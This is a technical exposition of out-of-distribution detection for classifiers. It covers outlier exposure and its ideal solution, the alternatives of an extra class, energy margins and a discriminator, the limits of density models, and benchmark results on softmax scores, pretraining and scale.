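$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{auxiliary}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \log p_k(x)\Big].$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy on labelled data, where $y$ is the correct class. The second is the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution, which is smallest when the classifier assigns each of the $K$ classes a probability of $1/K$. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term.

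Suppose a classifier with three classes gives an auxiliary outlier the logits (4, 1, 0), and so an MSP of 93.6%. The second term is then 2.40, and its minimum is $\log 3 \approx 1.10$. Its gradient with respect to each logit is $p_k - 1/K$, here 0.60, −0.29 and −0.32. A small training step on those logits therefore lowers the first and raises the other two, which flattens the probabilities. Giving every outlier a random class label would have the same effect on average.

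### The training procedure

In the 2018 experiments that introduced the method, Hendrycks and colleagues mostly applied it to classifiers that they had already trained:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled data.
2. Choose a large and varied outlier collection, and remove anything that also appears in the familiar data or the OOD test data. For CIFAR classifiers they used 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small photographs from the web, without the CIFAR images in it. For text classifiers they used sentences from Wikipedia.
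3. Draw a batch of labelled examples and a batch of outliers. Liu and colleagues, who copied the training settings, used 128 and 256 images.
4. Compute the loss with $\lambda = 0.5$ for images or $\lambda = 1.0$ for text, and update the weights of the whole network.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for a few passes over the labelled data, ten for most of the image classifiers and two for the text classifiers.
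6. Compute the MSP of new inputs as before, and flag those below a threshold.

They chose $\lambda$ so that classification accuracy barely changed. They compared values using noise and distorted versions of familiar images, such as photographs cut into 16 tiles and shuffled. Unlike tuning ODIN, this required no samples of the test outliers. They also found that training a network on labelled data and outliers from the start tends to work better than fine-tuning, but takes longer.

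Both the training target and the detection score can be changed. If some classes are much more common than others, the target for outliers could be the class frequencies instead of equal probabilities. The MSP uses only the top class's probability, although training pushes all the class probabilities toward equality on outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues got somewhat better detection by using the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution as the score.

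### The ideal solution

With unlimited data and a network that can produce any output for any input, training could minimize the loss at each input separately. Bitterwolf and colleagues worked out what the network would output after this training.

At an input $x$, familiar examples contribute to the loss in proportion to $f_{\text{in}}(x)$ and auxiliary outliers in proportion to $\lambda f_{\text{out}}(x)$, where $f_{\text{out}}$ now describes the auxiliary outliers. Let

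$$q(x) = \frac{f_{\text{in}}(x)}{f_{\text{in}}(x) + \lambda f_{\text{out}}(x)}.$$

This is the probability that $x$ is familiar if there are $\lambda$ outliers for every familiar input. With $\lambda = 0.5$, for example, the classifier learns as if one input in three were an outlier. As before, $\eta_k$ is the true probability of class $k$ for a familiar input. Apart from a factor that does not depend on the network's output, the expected loss at $x$ is

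$$-q\sum_k \eta_k \log p_k \;-\; (1-q)\sum_k \frac{1}{K}\log p_k \;=\; -\sum_k t_k \log p_k, \qquad t_k = q\,\eta_k + \frac{1-q}{K}.$$

The task is to choose probabilities $p_k$ that sum to one and make this as small as possible. At the minimum, a Lagrange multiplier $\beta$ for the constraint gives $t_k / p_k = \beta$ for every class. Since the $t_k$ and the $p_k$ both sum to one, $\beta$ must be 1, so $p_k = t_k$. The MSP of the ideal network is therefore

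$$\text{MSP} = q\Big(\max_k \eta_k - \frac{1}{K}\Big) + \frac{1}{K}.$$

The score is the top class probability, as in ordinary training, when the input is certainly familiar, and $1/K$ when it is certainly an outlier. In between, the score moves from the first value to the second as the input becomes more likely to be an outlier. The predicted class stays the same because every class probability is multiplied by the same factor and then increased by the same amount.

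The ideal MSP exceeds the probability of a right answer, $q \max_k \eta_k$, by $(1-q)/K$. This difference is negligible with a thousand classes, but the MSP of a cat-and-dog classifier can never fall below 50%, even for a picture of an airplane. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rescaling the MSP so that $1/K$ becomes zero, which helps calibration but leaves the ranking of inputs unchanged.

### One score for two problems

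The ideal MSP can be low because the input is ambiguous or because it is unfamiliar. The following table gives the MSP and two other scores, discussed below, for five inputs to a ten-class classifier.

| Input | $q$ | Top class probability | Probability of a right answer | Ideal MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: familiar and clear | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B: familiar but ambiguous | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
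| C: half-unfamiliar but clear-looking | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| D: familiar but impossible to classify | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| E: certain outlier | 0 | – | 0 | 0.1 |

Images B and C both score 0.5. For B the calculation is $1 \times (0.5 - 0.1) + 0.1$, and for C it is $0.5 \times (0.9 - 0.1) + 0.1$. The other nine probabilities may not help distinguish them. If each image's remaining class probability is spread evenly, the network gives both 50% for the top class and 5.6% for each of the others.

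This hardly matters to an operator who only wants to know which answers to distrust, since the chance of a right answer is 50% for B and 45% for C. It matters more if the two problems call for different responses. A second opinion might settle B, while C may need a class that the classifier doesn't have.

It also matters if the two kinds of mistake have different costs. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derived the best rule for rejecting both errors and outliers. It says to reject an input when

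$$c_{\text{err}}\,\big(1 - \max_k \eta_k\big) + c_{\text{out}}\,\frac{f_{\text{out}}(x)}{f_{\text{in}}(x)} > c_{\text{in}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{err}}$ is the penalty for accepting a wrong answer on a familiar input, $c_{\text{out}}$ the penalty for accepting an outlier and $c_{\text{in}}$ the penalty for rejecting a familiar input. The penalties also reflect how common outliers are. The rule reduces to Chow's rule when $c_{\text{out}} = 0$, and only the density ratio remains when $c_{\text{err}} = 0$.

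Let $\lambda = 1$, so that the density ratio is 0 for B and 1 for C. Suppose first that outliers are the main danger, with $c_{\text{err}} = 0.3$, $c_{\text{out}} = 0.5$ and $c_{\text{in}} = 0.2$. The left side is 0.15 for B and 0.53 for C, so the rule accepts B and rejects C. Now suppose that ordinary errors are the main danger, with $c_{\text{err}} = 0.75$, $c_{\text{out}} = 0.05$ and the same $c_{\text{in}}$. The left side is 0.375 for B and 0.125 for C, so the rule rejects B and accepts C. No threshold on the ideal MSP can produce either pair of decisions, because B and C have the same score.

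Changing $\lambda$ would break the tie, because it changes $q$ for every input that could be either familiar or an outlier. With $\lambda = 0.5$, image C has $q = 0.67$ and an MSP of 0.63, so it looks safer than B. With suitable thresholds, a $\lambda$ of about 7 would reproduce the best rule for the first set of costs, and a $\lambda$ of about 0.1 would do so for the second. But the operator would have to retrain the classifier whenever the costs changed. If the classifier provided the two quantities separately, the operator could combine them differently instead.

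Images D and E show a more extreme version of the problem, for which Bitterwolf and colleagues give an example. A classifier has to name the country that issued a one-euro coin from a photograph of one side. One side has a national design, and the other is the same for every country. If half of the training photographs show the common side, the best possible classifier gives every country the same probability for those photographs. Outlier exposure with pictures of poker chips teaches it to do the same for poker chips, so it cannot distinguish them from the common side of a coin. It therefore fails as an outlier detector, but it works well as a warning against wrong answers, because any country it names for the common side is a guess.

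### Three alternatives

All three of the main alternatives use the same auxiliary outliers, but they keep the two quantities apart.

**An extra class.** The classifier gets an additional output for "none of these", and every auxiliary outlier has that label in training. The ideal network gives the extra class a probability of $1-q$ and each ordinary class $q\,\eta_k$. One minus the extra class's probability is $q$, which measures only whether the input is an outlier. The largest ordinary-class probability is $q \max_k \eta_k$, the probability of a right answer. In the coin example, $q$ is 1 for the common side and 0 for a poker chip. With 20 countries, the largest ordinary-class probability is 5% for the common side and 0 for the chip.

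*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant disease classification, treats the extra class as a rough upper bound on what is possible when the outliers are known and labelled during training, which it calls a strong but demanding assumption. Adding the class also disrupts the features of a trained classifier, so the study restarts training from a network pretrained on ImageNet. Outlier exposure keeps the same outputs and can fine-tune the existing classifier instead.

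**Energy margins.** Liu and colleagues fine-tune the energy score directly. They add a penalty to the usual loss when a familiar input's energy score is below an upper target $a$, and another when an outlier's energy score is above a lower target $b$. Each penalty is the square of the shortfall or excess, and together they have a weight of 0.1. Liu and colleagues searched for $a$ between 15 and 27 and for $b$ between 3 and 7. (Their paper lists these ranges under each other's names, but that way round the loss would not push the two groups apart.)

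For an input that could belong to either group, the expected penalty is $q(a - S)^2 + (1-q)(S - b)^2$, where $S$ is the energy score. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$S = q\,a + (1-q)\,b.$$

With targets of 23 and 5, the energy score would be 23 for image B and 14 for image C. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that the ideal network can reach these scores without classifying any worse, because adding a constant to all the logits changes the energy score but not the usual loss. Its MSP remains $\max_k \eta_k$, which is 0.5 for B and 0.9 for C, and can still be used to detect errors.

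**A separate discriminator.** A discriminator is a second classifier with only two answers, "familiar" and "outlier". If its output for "familiar" is $d$, its expected loss at an input is $-q\log d - (1-q)\log(1-d)$, which is smallest when $d$ equals $q$, the probability that the input is familiar. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend training it together with the ordinary classifier, as one network with $K+1$ outputs, where the first $K$ give the class probabilities and the last is the discriminator. The two tasks have separate losses but share the network's internal features, and in their tests this sharing improved both tasks. The discriminator can also learn from unlabeled familiar data, which outlier exposure and the extra class cannot use directly.

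| Training method | Ideal outputs | Outlier score alone? | Top class probability alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | $q\,\eta_k + (1-q)/K$ | no | no |
| Extra class | $q\,\eta_k$ and $1-q$ | yes | yes, after dividing by $q$ |
| Energy margins | $\eta_k$, and an energy score that rises with $q$ | yes | yes |
| Classifier and discriminator | $\eta_k$ and $q$ | yes | yes |

The ideal energy score, the ideal discriminator and one minus the probability of the extra class are equivalent as outlier scores, since each depends only on $q$ and increases with it. They are also the best possible scores if the outliers encountered in deployment come from the same distribution as the auxiliary outliers.

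The MSP after outlier exposure is not equivalent to them, or to the probability of a right answer, even though the formula for that probability looks similar. If image C's top class probability were 0.92 instead of 0.9, its chance of a right answer would be 0.46, still below B's, but its ideal MSP would be 0.51, above B's. The rankings differ because subtracting $1/K$ gives the classifier's confidence more influence.

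These differences were small in practice. When Bitterwolf and colleagues trained all four methods in much the same way, no method was consistently the best. Hendrycks and colleagues, however, had earlier found that classifiers with a reject class were less competitive than ordinary classifiers with outlier exposure.

### Is a uniform target too blunt?

Outlier exposure trains a classifier toward the same uniform target for every outlier. In *AOE*, Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) consider a classifier for cats, dogs and trucks that trains on school buses as outliers. A bus looks more like a truck than a cat, but the uniform target ignores this and gives all three classes the same probability. They call this over-softening and argue that it reduces the gap between the scores of familiar inputs and outliers.

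To fix this, they use a softened version of the classifier's own prediction as the target. If the logits for cat, dog and truck are 0, 0 and 3, the classifier gives "truck" a probability of 91%. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 3 gives a target of 58% for "truck" and 21% for each of the others, whereas outlier exposure uses a third for each. The method learns the temperature during training, and outlier exposure is the limit as the temperature goes to infinity.

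The theoretical argument for this is incomplete. Wan and colleagues derive an upper limit on the gap between the average scores and show that flattening the outliers' predictions too far can reduce that limit, but reducing the limit does not prove that the gap itself shrinks. At any temperature above 1, only a uniform prediction equals its own softened version, so the new target still pulls predictions toward uniform, but more gently. The case for the new target rests mainly on the experiments, in which it detected outliers somewhat better than outlier exposure did.

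### Density estimation as discrimination against noise

Another approach trains a density model to learn $f_{\text{in}}$ from familiar data, without auxiliary outliers, and flags inputs where the density is low. Bitterwolf and colleagues show that this amounts to choosing uniform noise as the outliers.

If every pixel lies between 0 and 1, uniform noise has a density of 1 everywhere. The ideal discriminator between familiar images and noise is therefore

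$$q(x) = \frac{f_{\text{in}}(x)}{f_{\text{in}}(x) + \lambda}.$$

This rises whenever $f_{\text{in}}$ rises. With $\lambda = 1$, for example, densities of 0.5, 2 and 8 become 0.33, 0.67 and 0.89, which keeps them in the same order. So a perfect density model and a perfect discriminator against noise have the same AUROC on every test.

Distinguishing photographs from noise teaches a network little about other photographs. In an experiment with CIFAR-10, the loss of a discriminator trained on this task fell almost to zero within a few passes over the data. Its AUROC was 100% on noise but averaged 46% on seven other outlier collections, slightly worse than chance. PixelCNN++, a density model, also reached 100% on noise, but its AUROC on house numbers was 7%, so it nearly always ranked them as more familiar than the CIFAR-10 photographs it was trained on. Bitterwolf and colleagues explain that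 random noise will practically never produce a realistic image, so neither kind of training constrains what the model does with unfamiliar photographs. They attribute the differences between the models' results to chance.

Better models of the density would not necessarily solve this. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that a density depends on the coordinates used to describe the data. Stretching a region spreads its probability over more space and lowers the density there. If $z = g(x)$ is an invertible change of coordinates in one dimension, then

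$$f_Z(z) = \frac{f_X(x)}{|g'(x)|}.$$

Suppose a measurement $x$ lies between 0 and 1 and has the density $2x$. The density is 0.2 at $x = 0.1$ and 1.8 at $x = 0.9$, so the first point looks more suspicious. If someone records $z = x^2$ instead, the density is 1 everywhere and no point stands out. If they record $z = x^4$, the density is 50 at the first point and 0.6 at the second, so the second looks more suspicious. The measurements contain the same information in all three cases.

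Le Lan and Dinh argue that, with unlimited data, whether a point is an anomaly should not depend on the choice of coordinates. They show that a suitable change of coordinates can make almost any distribution uniform, or put its points in any order of density. They conclude that density-based detection relies on unstated assumptions, which researchers should make explicit.

Using auxiliary outliers is one way to remove the dependence on coordinates. A change of coordinates divides $f_{\text{in}}$ and $f_{\text{out}}$ by the same number at each point, so their ratio and $q$ stay the same. The result then depends on the choice of outliers, but not on the coordinates used to record the data.

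### Outliers unlike those in training

Every formula above for $q$ uses the density of the auxiliary outliers, but the outliers encountered in use may have a completely different distribution. Suppose that at some input the density is 0.001 for familiar data, 0.0001 for the auxiliary outliers and 1 for the outliers in use. With $\lambda = 1$, the ideal discriminator for the auxiliary outliers gives this input a 91% chance of being familiar. The ideal discriminator for the outliers in use would give 0.1%. Training on more auxiliary data of the same kind would only bring a discriminator closer to the wrong answer of 91%.

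The classifier's own uncertainty can help in such a case. If the top class probability is only 0.3, multiplying it by $q = 0.9$ gives 0.27, so the input would be rejected at a threshold of 0.5. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend $q \max_k \eta_k$ for unknown situations, computed either with an extra class or with a discriminator and a classifier that share features. Other scores can do better when the auxiliary outliers are well chosen, but this one depends less on that choice.

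Many inputs are also so unlike both the familiar data and the auxiliary outliers that training barely constrains the network's output on them. The equivalences between methods hold for ideal networks, and Bitterwolf and colleagues note that real ones may approach the ideal arbitrarily slowly. Until a network is close to the ideal, its response to a new kind of outlier depends on the cues it has learned.

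The cues a classifier learns from auxiliary outliers can be useless for detecting other outliers. If the familiar images and the auxiliary outliers were resized with different software settings, a network can separate them perfectly by the traces this leaves in the pixels. Bitterwolf and colleagues saw training losses close to zero in such cases and no benefit on other outliers. When Hendrycks and colleagues made outliers by adding noise to familiar images, the classifier memorized the noise pattern and was no better at detecting anything else. With text, they had to process the Wikipedia sentences to look more like the familiar data, because otherwise the network might find an easy way to tell them apart.

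Outlier exposure can also lower confidence on inputs that the classifier should handle. In tests by Li and colleagues, it reduced accuracy by more than ten percentage points on images with a covariate shift. Under the ideal solution, accuracy would not fall as long as $q$ is above zero, because the top class stays the same. But shifted images may lie where familiar examples are so rare that the outliers largely determine what the network learns.

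Hendrycks and colleagues hoped that training on varied, realistic outliers would teach a classifier cues that also help it detect new kinds of outliers, and sometimes it did. After exposure to ordinary photographs, a classifier for house numbers became better at detecting emojis. But Li and colleagues found no improvement when they tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on handwritten digits, probably because the digits look so different from natural images.

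## Experiments with softmax scores

In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel tested the MSP on ordinary classifiers for images, text and speech, mostly small networks. The digit classifier had three layers of 256 neurons, and the film review classifier averaged word vectors and applied a linear function. The photograph classifier was a 40-layer convolutional network. The table shows some of the results for images and text.

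| Classifier's task | Share of answers wrong | AUROC for wrong answers | Outliers | AUROC for outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.7% | 97% | typeface characters | 85% |
| Photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 5.0% | 93% | scenes | 95% |
| Photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 20.7% | 87% | scenes | 91% |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 11.9% | 82% | product reviews | 95% |
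| Newsgroup posts, 15 topics | 7.3% | 89% | five other topics | 75% |
| News stories, 40 topics | 7.6% | 91% | 12 other topics | 95% |
| Parts of speech in newswire text | 3.7% | 96% | tweets | 80% |
| Parts of speech in newswire text | 3.7% | 96% | weblogs | 61% |

All of these are better than chance, but a high AUROC can still mean many false alarms when errors are rare. On CIFAR-10, where one answer in twenty is wrong, the AUPR for finding errors was 43%. So, averaged over all levels of recall, more than half of the flagged answers would be correct answers.

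The confidence values were often far too high. The digit classifier assigned an average confidence of 92% to typeface characters, about the same as the 91% it assigned to the pure noise mentioned earlier.

The weakest result, 61%, is the last one in the table. A program trained to label parts of speech in newswire text gave words from weblogs a mean confidence of 93%, compared with 81% for words from tweets. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that weblogs are closer in style to newswire, and they mark the weblog examples as unusually close to the training data. It is debatable whether this result is a failure, because the same parts of speech appear in weblogs. If the program labels most of the words correctly, its high confidence is appropriate.

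### Noise that does not confuse the classifier

In their speech experiments, Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a recurrent network to recognize the sounds in English recordings, then mixed in noise from airports, restaurants, trains and other places at 30% volume. People could still understand the speakers, but the recognizer's error score more than doubled. The MSP separated noisy from clean recordings with an AUROC of 98% to 100%. Chinese speech was harder to detect, with an AUROC of 85%.

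They then repeated the test with a different network, which labelled one short slice of sound at a time. Noise hardly affected its error rate, which was 29.7% on the normal test recordings and 30.4% on the distorted ones. The MSP now did much worse, with an AUROC of 75% for airport noise, 70% for car noise and 68% for restaurant noise. Hendrycks and Gimpel argue that the softmax values carried little information about the noise because it barely hurt the classifier. The two networks differ in other ways, so the comparison is not controlled, but the explanation fits the theory that the MSP estimates how certain the label is, since the noise had not made the labels much less certain.

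To use the information about the noise that was still available, Hendrycks and Gimpel added a second part to the network that reconstructs the input. They also trained another component to tell clean recordings from ones with artificial noise. This "abnormality module" raised the average AUROC from 80% to 97%, even though the test used different kinds of noise from those in training.

### Large label sets

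CIFAR-10 has ten fairly distinct classes, so experiments on it don't reveal the problem of similar classes sharing the probability. In their 2022 paper on large-scale settings, Hendrycks and colleagues found that the max logit was only slightly better than the MSP on CIFAR-10, with an average AUROC of 90.22% against 90.08%. The difference grew when they used ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, on datasets with more classes, such as Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene.

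| Familiar data | Outliers | AUROC of MSP | AUROC of max logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | textures | 80% | 87% |
| ImageNet-1K | scenes from Places365 | 79% | 83% |
| ImageNet-1K | scenes from LSUN | 75% | 77% |
| Places365 | computer-generated blobs | 72% | 98% |
| Places365 | textures | 65% | 79% |
| Places365 | other kinds of scene | 61% | 64% |

Across all five outlier collections for Places365, which include two kinds of noise, the max logit raised the average from 76.0% to 85.8%. About half of that gain comes from the blobs. On other kinds of scene, the outliers closest to the training data, the gain was only three points.

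For all three networks trained on ImageNet-21K, the MSP did worse than chance (an AUROC below 50%) on six of the ten groups of unfamiliar species, including fish, insects and mammals. An image of a new fish species therefore usually had a higher MSP than an image from a known class. The max logit raised the AUROC to about 50% or a little above on most of these groups, but on mammals it was slightly worse than the MSP for two of the networks.

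The gain was largest for photographs that can have several labels at once. If a picture shows a person on a bicycle with a dog, softmax has to divide the probability among three correct labels, which leaves about a third for each. The max logit doesn't have this limit, and it raised the AUROC from 74.2% to 90.9% on PASCAL VOC and from 70.7% to 90.3% on MS-COCO, two collections of such photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues also scored every pixel in real driving scenes, where the AUROC rose from 87.7% to 92.6%. The AUPR rose only from 3.7% to 5.4%, because very few pixels belong to unfamiliar objects.

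*Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), which starts from a large pretrained vision model, reports a similar advantage on ImageNet-1K. The average AUROC was 82.0% for the MSP and 88.2% for both the max logit and the energy score. The outliers were images of textures, scenes, plants and animals.

But these outliers differ from ImageNet photographs in more than their classes. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) tried to remove the other differences. They took their outliers from ImageNet-21K, which has the same origin as ImageNet-1K, and left out classes that overlap with the familiar ones or look just like them. For instance, they dropped "viola" because people can hardly tell a viola from a violin, which is a familiar class. The resulting dataset has 31,807 images in 637 classes.

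On these images, the max logit's advantage over the MSP shrank to 0.7 points, from 3.3 points on outliers from a different source. The average AUROC over 13 convolutional networks was 79.8% for the MSP, 80.5% for the max logit and 79.9% for the energy score.

Yang and colleagues also checked whether the remaining gain came from outliers looking more suspicious or familiar images looking less suspicious, since either can raise a detector's AUROC. The max logit ranked the outliers almost exactly as the MSP did, but it ranked misclassified familiar images as safer, as with the sled dog example from the theory. This helps with finding new classes but not with catching wrong answers. When Yang and colleagues counted misclassified familiar images as inputs to flag, the MSP scored 86.9% and the max logit 84.1%.

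### Uncertainty about the label

Li and colleagues think that no better formula for the score will solve this. They distinguish label uncertainty, which is about which of the known classes is right, from OOD uncertainty, which is about whether the input comes from the training distribution at all. The MSP, the max logit, the energy score and entropy all use label uncertainty as a substitute for OOD uncertainty. This fails when a familiar input has an uncertain label or when an outlier gets a confident prediction.

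ImageNet-1K has many examples of the first case. Each photograph has one official label, but human annotators often found several that apply. Li and colleagues tried to separate the photographs with several valid labels from the ImageNet-OOD images, using five networks that ranged from a small ResNet to one pretrained on internet-scale data. The AUROC was only about 60%, even though the photographs with several labels come from the distribution the classifiers were trained or tested on. The figure describes what would happen in an application where most scenes contain several objects, but not ImageNet as a whole, because this subset is deliberately hard.

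For the second case they used photographs of striped surfaces, one of the categories in the Textures collection. "Striped" is not an ImageNet class, but the networks often classified these images with very high confidence, and every score performed close to chance. Li and colleagues illustrated the mechanism with a smaller experiment, in which they trained a small network to distinguish cars from trucks and then tested it on dogs. The network classified the dogs as trucks, with almost the same distribution of confidence as for real trucks. The pictures were clear, so bad labels were not the cause. The network had learned features that separate trucks from cars, and the dogs fell on the truck side.

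To find out how common such cases are, they tested 14 networks with ImageNet-1K as the familiar data and three outlier collections: ImageNet-OOD, Textures, and iNaturalist (plants and animals). They set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar images. On average, the MSP then accepted 66.5% of the outliers, and the other three scores also accepted more than 60%. These results are consistent with the AUROC of about 80% that Yang and colleagues measured on ImageNet-OOD, because the AUROC covers all thresholds, not just this strict one.

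Li and colleagues make the same case for text with BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The model was 96.3% accurate on the kind of data it was trained on. On sentence pairs based on image captions, all four scores accepted at least 95% of the pairs, which is no better than chance. On pairs adapted from questions about Wikipedia, the detailed results show 83% to 88% accepted, though the main text of the paper gives a figure above 92%. The caption test is weaker evidence than it looks, because the caption pairs have the same three possible answers as the training data. This makes it a covariate shift, and low confidence isn't warranted when the model still answers correctly. The result matters much more for detecting changes in the type of text than for detecting wrong answers.

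### What the features can separate

Some detectors ignore the logits and use the features, the numbers in the network's last layer before the logits. A common one is the Mahalanobis distance. If $h$ is the feature vector of an input, $\mu_c$ the average feature vector of class $c$ and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the familiar features, the score is

$$-\min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_c).$$

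A low score means that the input is far from every class. The distance measure gives less weight to directions in which familiar inputs vary a lot.

The Mahalanobis distance can fail in the same way as the MSP. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. The task didn't require the network to tell cats from dogs, and their features overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%.

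They then asked how much of the failure any detector could avoid, using what they call an oracle:

1. Take a trained network and compute the features of familiar images and of outliers from one collection.
2. Train a linear classifier on these features to separate the two groups. A real detector could not do this, because it would not have the outliers.
3. Measure the oracle's AUROC on images that it has not seen.

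They treat the oracle's shortfall from 100% as irreducible error, meaning outliers that no detector could find from these features. This limit would also apply to the MSP, because the logits are computed from the same features. But the oracle only estimates the limit, since a more flexible classifier might find differences that a linear one misses.

A second source of error is easier to reduce in principle. Most directions in the feature space don't help identify outliers and add noise to the distance. When Li and colleagues used the outliers to pick the most useful directions, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than ten points on average. But the most useful directions differed between sets of outliers. With one of the networks, the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse on Textures and iNaturalist.

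Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, reports the same kind of gap on other data, with detectors that measure how a network responds to small disruptions. Over 19 test settings, a classifier with access to the outliers reached an AUROC of 87% to 100%, and no detector without that access closed the gap. However, even a large gap does not by itself show that a detector has failed, because a classifier with access to the outliers can separate any two groups that differ, including two that the network was trained on. For example, one detector had an AUROC of 32.6% on office memos, far worse than chance, while the classifier scored 100%. But memos were one of the network's training classes, so accepting them was correct. After the network was retrained without memos, the detector's AUROC was 91.1%.

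Combining feature-based and logit-based scores might help if they fail on different images. Li and colleagues tested this by putting the Mahalanobis score and the MSP on the same scale and adding them. For some networks, the sum did better than either score alone on Textures, but it had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. ViM, a more elaborate combination, was no more consistent.

They also tested Bayesian methods, which average the predictions of many plausible versions of a classifier, so the result is less confident where the versions disagree. In an experiment with airplanes, dogs and trucks, detection got worse as the training set grew. With more data, the plausible versions increasingly agree, even about outliers, until the average behaves like a single classifier. They thought that outlier exposure and an extra class for outliers did not remove the basic problem either.

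### Pretraining and scale

If a network misses dogs because it never had to learn what distinguishes them from cats, one remedy is to train it on more data. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) started with a vision transformer trained on ImageNet-21K and trained it further on CIFAR-100. A vision transformer is a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. With CIFAR-10 as the outliers, the plain MSP reached an AUROC of 91.9% and the Mahalanobis distance reached 95.5%, compared with a previous best of about 85%. The researchers scored 96% when they did a slightly easier version of the task themselves.

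Hendrycks and colleagues objected that more than 1,000 classes in ImageNet-21K overlap with CIFAR-10, so the network had seen labeled cats and trucks during pretraining, although the test treated these classes as unfamiliar. On their unfamiliar species, which do not overlap with ImageNet-21K, a vision transformer was no better than a convolutional network. With the MSP, the average AUROC was 53.7% for the transformer and 54.6% for the convolutional network.

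Two other results from Fort and colleagues bear on this objection. A vision transformer pretrained without labels reached only 81.3% with the MSP, while one that was pretrained with labels and equally accurate on CIFAR-100 reached 88.8%, so the labels seem to matter. But a large convolutional network with the same labelled pretraining and slightly higher accuracy than the main vision transformer reached only 83.7%. It had also seen the overlapping classes, so the overlap cannot be the whole explanation.

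Li and colleagues accept that pretraining over many classes generally helps. Across 54 networks, they found that the MSP's AUROC tended to rise with accuracy on ImageNet. Among the most accurate networks, those whose pretraining had included ImageNet-21K, the source of the ImageNet-OOD images, had a much higher AUROC but hardly any higher accuracy. This benefits an operator if the pretraining data cover the outliers that will turn up in use, but it is little evidence of how well the MSP detects objects absent from those data.

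They tested the effect of scale directly with 12 networks, from an 18-layer ResNet to ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large vision transformer pretrained on 142 million images. The following figures come from their larger comparison of 14 networks and give the share of outliers accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images.

| Network | ImageNet-OOD, MSP | ImageNet-OOD, max logit | Textures, MSP | Textures, max logit |
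|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77% | 80% | 66% | 54% |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 70% | 71% | 55% | 47% |
| ViT-G/14 DINOv2 | 56% | 45% | 48% | 34% |

The improvement is large, and it also changes which score is better on ImageNet-OOD. But even in the best of these results, a third of the textures go undetected. In the scaling test, the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD fell very slowly as networks grew and was still above 5% for the largest one. The best of six detectors performed worse than the oracle at every size. Li and colleagues conclude that scale does not fix the mismatch between the two kinds of uncertainty. The results support that, but they also show that the mismatch does less harm in a better network, because a network that has learned more distinctions is less likely to confuse a dog with a truck.

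*Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) tested two detectors on 59 combinations of a pretrained network and a task, in images and text. Both detectors use the features of the unchanged network instead of softmax scores, and neither needs labels. One measures the Mahalanobis distance to a single average of all familiar data, and the other trains a small diffusion model on the features. The better detector varied from test to test with weaker networks, but the difference became negligible with the strongest ones, DINOv3 for images and Qwen3 for text.

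On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, the diffusion detector reached 94.3% without further training of the network. Fort and colleagues had needed labelled training to get a similar result. DINOv3 was trained on a huge collection of images, so the question about overlap applies here too.

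## Experiments with outlier exposure

Hendrycks and colleagues introduced outlier exposure (OE) in 2018 and tested it on classifiers for five image collections and three text collections. They tested each classifier on eight to ten kinds of outliers, from random noise to photographs of unfamiliar scenes. The auxiliary outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images for the house number and CIFAR classifiers, and from a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes, excluding the images in ImageNet-1K, for the other two image classifiers.

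The table gives averages over all the test outliers. False alarms are the share of familiar images flagged at the threshold that catches 95% of outliers. Tiny ImageNet contains small photographs from 200 ImageNet classes.

| Familiar images | False alarms, MSP alone | False alarms, with OE | AUROC, MSP alone | AUROC, with OE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 6.3% | 0.1% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
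| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 9.5% | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 38.5% | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3% | 14.0% | 64.9% | 92.2% |
| Places365 | 63.5% | 28.2% | 66.5% | 90.6% |

The gains on text were just as large. At a threshold that catches 90% of outliers, the false alarm rate fell from 42.4% to 4.9% for newsgroup posts, from 43.5% to 0.8% for questions, and from 74.9% to 27.3% for film reviews.

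These averages mix easy outliers with hard ones. The results on the outliers closest to each image collection are much less even.

| Familiar images | Closest outliers | False alarms, MSP alone | False alarms, with OE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 43.5% | 28.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 64.9% | 62.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 800 other ImageNet classes | 67.3% | 11.6% |
| Places365 | 69 other kinds of scene | 87.3% | 87.5% |

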